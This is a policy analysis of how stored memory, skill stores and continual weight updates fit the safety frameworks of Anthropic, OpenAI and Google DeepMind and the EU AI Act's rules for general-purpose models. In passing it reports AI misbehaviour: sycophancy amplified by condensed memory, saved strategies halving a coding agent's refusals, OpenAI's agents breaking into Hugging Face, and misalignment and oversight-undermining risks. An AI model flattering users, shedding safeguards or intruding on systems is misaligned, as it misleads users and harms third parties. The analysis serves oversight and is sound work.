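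Anthropic also restricts what memory can hold. Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that on, and it never saves government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Google has excluded users under 18 from saving information in Gemini, according to its *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The delays in bringing ChatGPT's and Gemini's memory features to Europe may owe more to privacy law than to any safety test.

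### Memory and the system cards

Companies publish their tests for unintended behavior and for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks in a model card, which some call a system card. The important question for memory features is what testers connected to the model during those tests.

Testers could test the model alone or give it a memory tool, such as the one Anthropic offers developers in beta, which lets Claude keep files in a folder and read them later. The tool matters for capability, because a model that can keep notes may get further on a long hacking task than one that loses track of its early steps. But testing with it would reveal little about a chatbot that has had six months of conversations with one person. For that, testers would need the product's own memory feature, with realistic memories already in it. Testing the feature on a new account would be very close to testing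 the model alone.

Timing makes this harder because memory features can change between model releases. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, and Anthropic merged chat and Cowork memory in August, both as product changes rather than as part of a new model. A system card published before either change could cover only the earlier version of that feature. The next card could cover the new version if testers used the new memory and the card recorded the memory's contents.

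The memory announcements from OpenAI (one post), Anthropic (two posts) and Google (an August 2025 post and a January 2026 paper) contain no biology or cyber evaluation with memory on, and none refers readers to a system card for one. The companies may have run such tests for a model release or kept the results private. But customers cannot tell from these announcements whether the model's published safety results apply with memory on.

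### Does memory need a safety assessment of its own?

There is a decent case for treating memory as an ordinary product feature, because it adds text to the model's context and doesn't change the weights. Someone who wants ChatGPT to know about their job can paste in a paragraph about it, and nobody thinks that calls for a new safety assessment. The first version of ChatGPT's memory did little more than save users that step. Google's release notes from 2024 to 2026 also list many features that change Gemini's input, including file uploads, connected apps and scheduled tasks. Publishing a system card for each one would produce a lot of documents, most of which would go unread.

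This argument works quite well for dangerous capabilities. A model that cannot help design a pathogen is unlikely to learn how from stored details about a user, such as their holidays, and there is no direct evidence that consumer memory features have given any model a dangerous capability.

The comparison with pasted text works less well for propensities. Someone who pastes in a paragraph knows what it contains. With the newer memory features, software chooses what to keep, summarizes it, and decides when to use it, so the user may not be able to see everything that affected the answer. In sycophancy experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Bensal and colleagues, some models agreed with the user far more often when given a condensed memory than when given the original conversations. A company can therefore change how its product behaves by rewriting the memory software, without changing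 the model.

Anthropic's account supports the view that the safety of Claude's answers doesn't depend on the weights alone. When Anthropic tested the memory feature, it found responses that needed work, and it fixed them by changing the memory rather than retraining Claude.

Memory in agents also raises the question of who tracks changes to it. Hyrax complains that Cowork's shared memory gives each engineer's agent a separate, changeable set of background facts, outside the version control that software teams use to record changes to their code. Hyrax is a vendor writing about another company's product, but the complaint is reasonable. Companies can keep such a record for memory. According to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic launches Memory in Claude Agents for enterprise*, Anthropic logs every change to memory in its enterprise agents and lets customers roll changes back.

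A full system card for every memory update would be excessive. But when a company changes how memory is built, turns it on by default, or connects it to an agent that can act, it changes the system people use, and users would learn much more from a page of test results than from a paragraph of assurances. Anthropic had apparently done the testing for such a page in October 2025, but it published the names of the tests and not the results.

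## What do the developers' safety frameworks require when a released system changes?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for a few dangerous abilities and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Such a framework also needs a reassessment trigger, meaning an event, amount of change or date that requires the company to assess the model again. Without one, the company could keep relying on its first assessment for as long as the model stayed in service.

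To decide when to reassess a released system, Anthropic now relies mainly on a fixed schedule, OpenAI on a list of changes it considers significant, and Google on comparing new versions with the last version it fully tested. All three approaches work reasonably well for a discrete update that makes a model much more capable, but less well for stored memory and saved skills. None has a rule specifically for a model whose weights keep changing with use.

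### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) first appeared in September 2023, and the company has revised it eight times since. In the early versions, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Doubling both would count as a fourfold rise. Anthropic also promised an assessment after a set number of months' worth of fine-tuning and other later improvements.

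For products that change after release, the rule about months mattered more than the compute threshold. Fine-tuning a coding assistant every night on its users' reactions takes little computation compared with the original training, so effective compute might take years to rise fourfold. On a natural reading of the old rule, a few months of such fine-tuning would still have required Anthropic to test the model again.

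Anthropic first set the limit at three months, then raised it to six in October 2024. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and thought the extra days had made them better. The three-month limit had also pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. This is a weakness of deadlines, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a more thorough one would find.

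Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish one every three to six months and no longer includes the fourfold rule. Each report covers all models that are public on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic describes its evaluations and safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

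One advantage of the new schedule is that each report must cover every public model, so the next report will include a model whose capabilities have grown slowly since release, even if nobody noticed the change. But the policy does not say that Anthropic must run new evaluations for each report, so a report could rely on tests from the model's release. The policy also lets Anthropic analyze similar models as a group.

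The public could also wait about seven months to read about a change in a Risk Report, if the product changes the day after one report's cutoff date and the next report comes out six months after that one. Anthropic wants the reports to stay applicable for several months, which is reasonable for a model with fixed weights. But Cursor's five-hour training cycle for its Composer model would produce more than 800 versions in six months, and a Risk Report on such a product would cover only the version in use on one day.

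### Would gradual growth trigger an early update?

Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. It makes a similar promise for models that only its own staff use, with a deadline of 30 days after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

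Gradual growth in the capability of a model already in service would probably not trigger either promise, because the comparison is with the strongest model Anthropic has analyzed. Suppose that model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and an older model behind a coding assistant scores 70. Learning from use could lift the older model to 95 without triggering either promise. This makes some sense, because people who want the more dangerous ability can already get it from the stronger model, whose risks Anthropic has already made public. But the older model may have weaker safeguards.

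The requirements are less clear if the strongest model itself improves slowly. Suppose Anthropic releases a new version every month, each 4% more capable than the last. If it publishes a risk analysis for every version, it only has to compare each one with the previous month's, and no single step looks significant, although the model is 27% more capable after six months. If it publishes nothing about the minor versions, it still has to compare each one with the original, and the growth should count as significant at some point. The monthly analyses would at least keep the public informed. But Anthropic would be unlikely to publish an analysis for every nightly update, and it is unclear whether serving slightly different weights each morning counts as deploying a model.

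Anthropic has used a firmer reference point before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded it, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because the reference model stays fixed, small gains add up until they trigger a report.

The word "determine" also limits the promise, which applies only once Anthropic has noticed the gain and judged it significant. In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration in its model development straight away and might fail to do so in time in the future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A slow gain in one deployed product would be easier to miss than a change in the speed of progress across the company, which its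 managers watch closely. Anthropic also says in the filing that it is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### Memory, skills and filters at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy does not mention memory. Anthropic does not deploy a model when an assistant saves a note about its user or a script for later use, so neither would lead to an early update. The effects could still appear in the next Risk Report if someone at Anthropic looked for them, since the report must include evidence about the models' behavior as well as their capabilities.

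Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have one. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Saved skills seem more likely to make an agent better at hacking than at designing a pathogen, so the policy lacks a threshold for the dangerous ability an agent would most plausibly gain after release.

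Anthropic has a better safeguard against the risk that memory or fine-tuning makes a model more willing to help with a weapon. It promises to maintain classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Because classifiers do not rely on Claude's own refusals, they should still block a dangerous answer if those refusals weaken, provided the classifiers are switched on.

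*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an 11-month gap in the use of bioweapon filters on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Because the problem was outside the model, retesting the model's weights would not have found it. Anthropic's policy allows it to depart from the safeguards it has described as long as it tracks noteworthy departures and reports them, generally in the next Risk Report. Anthropic reported this departure, but long after the gap had opened.

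Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses at length misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which concerns larger models rather than a deployed model that changes with use. The claim most relevant to memory is that severe misalignment has low expected harm if it appears only in certain contexts. Stored memory is one such context. No heading in this part of the report mentions memory, though a more general heading could cover a test with memory.

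Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, including a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized this framework as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployments. Such provisions matter here because a company's staff may use a changing model long before its customers do.

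### OpenAI's list of significant changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold, which marks more dangerous ability. OpenAI records its test results in a Capabilities Report and its protections against severe harm in a Safeguards Report. A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

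OpenAI's framework covers a "new or updated deployment" if it could plausibly cross a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the resulting risks. A deployment includes more than the model, so the framework can cover changes outside the weights. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and a change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or adding "significant new features". A change in conditions counts if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

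When the provider of the hosted coding assistant from the first section adds stored memory, it introduces a new feature, and whether that feature is significant depends on what the old reports relied on. If the model is far below the High threshold, a saved note about where a team keeps its tests is not a significant change. If the model is above it, the Safeguards Report may depend on the model refusing harmful requests, which is one of the arguments OpenAI suggests for such a report. Shao and colleagues found that saved strategies could cut a coding agent's refusals almost in half, so a provider following OpenAI's wording would have good reason to test refusals with memory on before launch. OpenAI's memory announcements describe no such test. The Safety Advisory Group may have decided that the features were not significant, but outsiders would not know. OpenAI documents the group's decisions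 and lets employees ask for a summary.

The list does not cover the hundred scripts the assistant saves over the following months, because OpenAI would have taken no step that counts as a new or updated deployment. OpenAI tries to allow for this kind of growth in its original tests by giving the model the best available scaffolding (the tools and software that turn a model into an agent), using the most capable settings, and testing a version that hardly ever refuses. If those tests found the most the model could ever do, later growth in skills would not matter until the weights changed.

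OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that might emerge in real use, because scaffolding and the methods for getting more out of a model keep improving. Even a fixed model may therefore prove more capable than its assessment suggested. OpenAI promises to watch for better techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed, but this does not commit it to retesting models already in service.

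The discrete updates that OpenAI's framework covers include incremental ones with "unexpectedly significant increases" in capability. This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI promises to run its automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, but someone would have to measure a small update's capability gain first to know whether it is covered. OpenAI may well test most updates in practice, because it designed these evaluations to be cheap enough for frequent releases, but the framework doesn't oblige it to.

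A footnote in OpenAI's framework makes nightly weight updates even harder to catch. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it previously found to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is a sensible way to save effort on a single fine-tuned version. But if OpenAI fine-tuned a model every night, use of the exemption would depend on whether OpenAI measured the increase from the previous night or from the last full assessment, which the footnote doesn't specify. The exemption does not apply to a model that has already crossed the High threshold, as OpenAI's strongest models now have.

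Changes in propensity matter under this framework mainly when they weaken a safeguard. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The framework would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, released nine days after this version, under any reading of the list. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it handles persuasion under other policies.

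### OpenAI's framework for regulators

When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and is more specific about what happens after release.

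Before a release, OpenAI documents why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This provision suits systems that keep changing better than any other in these frameworks. If OpenAI wrote down that a model was safe because it refused certain requests, had no access to the internet and had fixed weights, it would know to review the model again when any of those changed. The framework gives no examples of such conditions, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the ones it documents. If it listed only incidents and new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), the list would not cover changes to the model's memory.

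For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI must reassess the model's risks and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification has been materially undermined. OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's products that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. The example about connections could cover memory, especially when OpenAI links it to an agent that can read a user's email, but OpenAI would still have to judge that the increase in risk was material.

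OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The exception for a planned release makes sense if customers move to the new model quickly. But if the old model stays in service, nobody has to look at how it has changed, and a company that releases models frequently will often have another one coming within a month.

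OpenAI can only know whether the exception for unchanged capabilities applies by testing the model. The framework provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. OpenAI says that it "may" run them "from time to time", so they are optional.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The breach was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

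OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by late November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and it linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version of the framework. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had expected to have new rules for this category, but the published rules were still the old ones when it rated the two models.

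OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes some new practices outside the framework. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research in sealed-off environments to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to the public. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use, and monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company.

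These practices focus on the period before release. A model that changes after its public release does not move to a new stage, so the rule about stages doesn't require another review. After release, OpenAI relies on its monitors to detect problems. The July incident happened before release, so it is understandable that OpenAI dealt with that period first.

### Google's comparison with the last full assessment

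Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. It sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. It also sets "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe risks. Google runs a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before the first external release of a new frontier model.

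Google treats later versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google calls such a change a "substantial modification", a phrase the EU AI Act defines differently.

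When a post-training run ends, Google checks whether selected versions have become more capable, always comparing them with the last version that went through a full assessment. It considers each version's origins, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run a light version of its tests for dangerous abilities.

This choice of reference point makes Google's rule the best of the three at catching gradual capability growth from weight updates. Suppose each update makes a model 3% more capable. Each version would differ little from its predecessor, but after ten updates the model would be about 34% more capable than the last fully assessed version, and Google would have to ask whether its earlier reasoning still held. The lighter checks in between do not reset the comparison.

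The rule could also miss a narrow gain, such as a coding model's improvement at explaining exploits, because general benchmarks may not detect it. Google can test such a model for dangerous abilities, but its framework does not require this after every update. The rule also concerns only capability, so it would not require a full assessment of an update that weakened a model's refusals without changing its abilities.

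It is also unclear how Google's rule would apply to continual weight updates, because the checks take place when a post-training run is complete. A model that learns from its users every night might complete a run every morning, and Google would need to decide which of hundreds of versions to check. Or the learning might count as one run that never ends, so the checks would never come due.

Stored memory and saved skills involve no post-training run, so they don't lead to a comparison. Like OpenAI, Google tries to anticipate them. It seeks to test models with suitable scaffolding, extra computing time for each answer and other additions, to assess the systems people are likely to build with them. This covers agents in principle, and Google's Big Sleep agent showed how much scaffolding can add to a model's abilities. But the tests can include only the systems that Google's staff think of,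 and a customer's agent might save a procedure that none of them had tried.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. This leaves some room for a model to improve after release. The framework doesn't specify the size of the margin, which Google may adjust if models improve faster than expected.

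Safety cases are the part of Google's framework that can address changes outside a model's weights. When a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards reduce the severe risks to an acceptable level. After release, Google "may" update the safety case, the safeguards and its estimate of the remaining risk based on post-market monitoring, including information about incidents. Internal reviewers must review any material update. If monitoring showed that users with long stored memories were getting past a safeguard, Google could address this through the same process without any change to the model. But Google does not commit to a schedule for these updates.

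Google periodically assesses models that reach a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. At this level, it can no longer rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control. The assessments can take the model's propensities into account, but Google does not say how often it carries them out.

### Are calendars and judgment good enough?

The companies give practical reasons for their flexible triggers. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. OpenAI wants methods that can keep up with more frequent releases. Google says that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. These are good reasons not to fix the content of a test years ahead, but weaker reasons to leave open whether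 a test happens at all, because a company can promise to retest a model every few months without deciding now which tests it will use.

Outside critics have concentrated on how firm the promises are. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated confidence level, it is also hard to tell at reassessment whether later evidence has left a company insufficiently sure.

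According to thezvi, Calvin criticizes Anthropic for giving up, in version 3, its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic replies that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. So if a Risk Report showed that a deployed model had become more dangerous, the policy would require Anthropic to explain why it was continuing, but would not always require it to stop.

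Anthropic's conclusions have some outside support. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Such outside opinions are valuable because the companies make most of the important judgments themselves. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one.

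A fixed schedule and a capability comparison would work better together than alone. A schedule catches slow changes that nobody has noticed, but it can leave a sudden one unexamined for months. A comparison can catch a sudden gain on the day of an update, but none of the companies promises to run one when a memory feature changes. The table shows how each framework treats the four kinds of change.

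| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All public models and some internal ones | New or updated deployments, including agents | Models that California and EU laws cover | Frontier models, tested with scaffolding where appropriate |
| Main trigger | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; sooner for a significantly more capable release | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | For EU models, grounds to think the safety justification has failed; a check every 6 months | A material gain since the last full assessment that could undermine the safety justification |
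| Stored memory | No trigger of its own | Only if it is a significant feature that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Only if it materially increases risk | No trigger of its own; monitoring may lead to a new safety case |
| Skill store | No trigger of its own | Possibly at launch, but not as skills accumulate | Only if it materially increases risk | Early tests may anticipate it; no later trigger |
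| Discrete update | In the next Risk Report, or sooner if the gain is significant | Yes, for a new frontier model or an unexpectedly large gain | Yes, if capabilities materially change | Comparison after post-training; full assessment if the gain is material |
| Continual weight updates | In the next Risk Report; an early update is unlikely | Unclear, because the starting point for measuring gains is not fixed | The 6-monthly check, with exceptions | Small gains add up, but it is unclear when a check is due |

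## When does a changed general-purpose model need a new assessment under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act binds companies even if they rewrite their own safety frameworks. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing the risks for as long as a model is in use. It does not list the changes after which a developer must test a general-purpose model again. The duty to assess continues when a developer changes its own model, but another firm that retrains the model will hardly ever take on that duty. Two documents from July 2025 give the detail: guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted.

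### Why the duties attach to the model

The Act mostly regulates AI systems according to their purpose. For example, a system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, and its provider must meet a long list of requirements. This works badly for a general-purpose model, because the same weights can be used in a recruiting tool, a coding assistant and a homework helper. Articles 51 to 55 therefore set separate duties for the companies that provide such models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these companies have a particular responsibility to firms that build products on their models, because those firms need to understand the models to meet their own obligations.

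Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and inform the firms that build on the model, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can add other models that it judges equally capable or influential. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

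A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot must meet the duties for the model as well as any duties for the system, even if it sells only the finished product.

### Further training by the same provider

The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and train new ones on the outputs of old ones, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

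Under this definition, neither a discrete update nor a nightly weight update creates a new model. But the duty to assess lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, so a provider cannot rely on its first assessment alone. The Commission expects providers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but it does not say how long the intervals should be or which decisions count as key. If every version counted as a new model, a company that shipped one every five hours would have to produce a complete set of documents each time, which nobody could do usefully.

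The definition also matters for models that start below the threshold. Their providers must track computation throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total passes $10^{25}$ operations. If a hypothetical model took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and its provider added $10^{21}$ every night, it would reach the threshold after 1,000 nights, or a little under three years. There is some doubt about whether training after release counts, because the Act's preamble refers to computation that enhances a model "prior to deployment". The Commission reads it more broadly and tells providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

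A provider above the threshold can also try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. For example, a provider that relied on weak benchmark scores would have to notify the Commission again if training on users' reactions made the model much stronger.

### When another firm retrains the model

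The European Commission treats a firm that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A firm that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the firm must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

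Take an invented example. A laboratory trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and another firm adjusts the weights every night on its customers' reactions, using $10^{21}$ operations each time. The Commission's rough formula for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 100 billion weights, $10^{21}$ operations would pay for training on about 1.7 billion tokens, which is a plausible amount for a busy product. One third of the original computation is $10^{25}$, so the firm would need

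$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{21}} = 10{,}000 \text{ nights},$$

or about 27 years, to reach the line.

If the firm does not know how much computation the laboratory used and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the $10^{25}$ threshold instead, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The table shows both cases and, for comparison, a firm that uses ten times as much computation for its training.

| Invented case | Line | Time to reach it at $10^{21}$ a night | Time to reach it at $10^{22}$ a night |
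|---|---|---|---|
| Firm knows the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations | $10^{25}$ | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| Firm does not know and cannot estimate it | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 years | 11 months |

All four figures assume that the nightly amounts add up, but the guidelines don't settle whether they do. The Commission writes of "the modification" in the singular. If each night's training is a separate modification, the firm in the example uses one ten-thousandth of the necessary amount each time and never becomes a provider. At $10^{21}$ a night this hardly matters, since no product is likely to keep the same underlying model for the 27 years it would take to reach the threshold. A firm that used $10^{23}$ a night would reach the threshold after 100 nights if the amounts add up, but would never reach it if each night counts separately.

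The guidelines also leave open what happens when several firms modify a model in turn. If one firm adds 20% of the original computation and a second then adds another 20%, the total exceeds a third, although neither firm's share does. A firm that moves its product to a newer base model each year presumably restarts the count each time.

The one-third threshold is a rough measure in any case, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how the training changed it. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a short run of training on harmless coding problems made small models answer less safely. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise or run firms that use AI, raise the same objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They add that firms further down the supply chain may struggle to measure the computation.

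Formally, the one-third compute threshold is only an indication, and a modification below it could still make a firm a provider if it significantly changed the model's capabilities. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold almost as a fixed test, stating that firms become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that reads this has little reason to check whether its small updates have made the model better at cyberattacks.

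Below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for assessing the model. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is difficult if it has published its weights and cannot see who is retraining them. A provider that runs the training on its own servers for a customer is better able to foresee these effects. The Commission would then decide case by case who had modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

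### What the Code of Practice requires after release

The guidelines determine who must assess a model, and the Code of Practice covers how and when. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments for models with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it, but following it is not conclusive proof that they have complied with the Act.

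Signatories run two levels of assessment. The lighter one consists of quick tests, such as automated evaluations, at "trigger points" throughout the model's lifecycle. Each company chooses its trigger points and must justify them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses to answer, or what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use tools. A company with nightly weight updates could promise to test after every 30 nights or every $10^{22}$ operations. The Code does not require a trigger point for any particular kind of change, and the quick tests don't have to meet its quality standards for full evaluations.

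In the full process, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. It must do this before it first releases a model and again whenever it has to update its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same wording on these conditions.

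A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's explanation "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues' examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through further training, extra tools or more computing time, and in how people use the model or build it into systems. Serious incidents and developments that make the old tests look inaccurate also count.

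The mention of propensities makes this broader than the companies' own rules, which mostly cover capability. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fell outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the Code, OpenAI would at least have had to consider it, because signatories must consider risks to public mental health when they list systemic risks. OpenAI could still have concluded that excessive flattery was not a systemic risk, because the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

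The Code also measures change from a sensible starting point, the explanation in the current report. The test is whether that explanation still holds, so small gains add up, as they do under Google's rule.

If a deliberate change to a model requires a new assessment, the company must finish the full process before it releases the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as requiring the full process before a significant update. Assessing a change before release suits discrete updates but is harder with nightly weight updates. Those are also deliberate, but most would change the model too little to require a new assessment. On the rare night when one was required, the company would have to notice the change by morning and hold that version back until the assessment was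 complete. It could do so only if its quick tests were good enough to detect the change.

### The six-month rule and similarly safe models

A regular deadline also covers slow changes that nobody has noticed. At least every six months, signatories must send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models on the market. Unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, these updates must rest on the full assessment process, although signatories can reuse any part that is still appropriate. The deadline would not apply to an older model that powers a coding assistant and keeps learning if its provider had several stronger models on sale.

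Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions. The first applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Read literally, this exception could never cover a model whose weights change every night. OpenAI's framework is looser because its test is whether capabilities have materially changed. The second exception applies if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

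The third covers "similarly safe or safer" models. A company compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and no known difference in its design, behavior or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to such a model or publish a summary of its report.

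A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full process, including a report to the AI Office. A nightly version that has passed only quick tests therefore cannot become the reference for the next one. But the comparison relies on "known" differences and light benchmarks, so it could miss a narrow change, as Google's could.

Under the Code, companies must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment and for safeguards that may stop working, but the Code lets each company decide how large it should be. The Model Report must describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A company planning continual weight updates would have to describe them there, so the AI Office should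 learn of the plan before the model has changed much.

### Do memory and skill stores count?

Samwald and colleagues say that the assessment should take in the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them, although their chapter is relevant to providers of models and not to AI systems. They also count a model with access to different tools as a different version of the same model. So a company apparently does not have to assess stored memory or a skill store separately, but it does have to consider how they could affect the model's risks.

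The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's rule on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects people to use it. If a chatbot has memory on by default, that context would naturally include a memory with realistic entries. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among its examples of suitable adjustments but does not mention memory, so a company could argue that a test with ordinary tools was enough.

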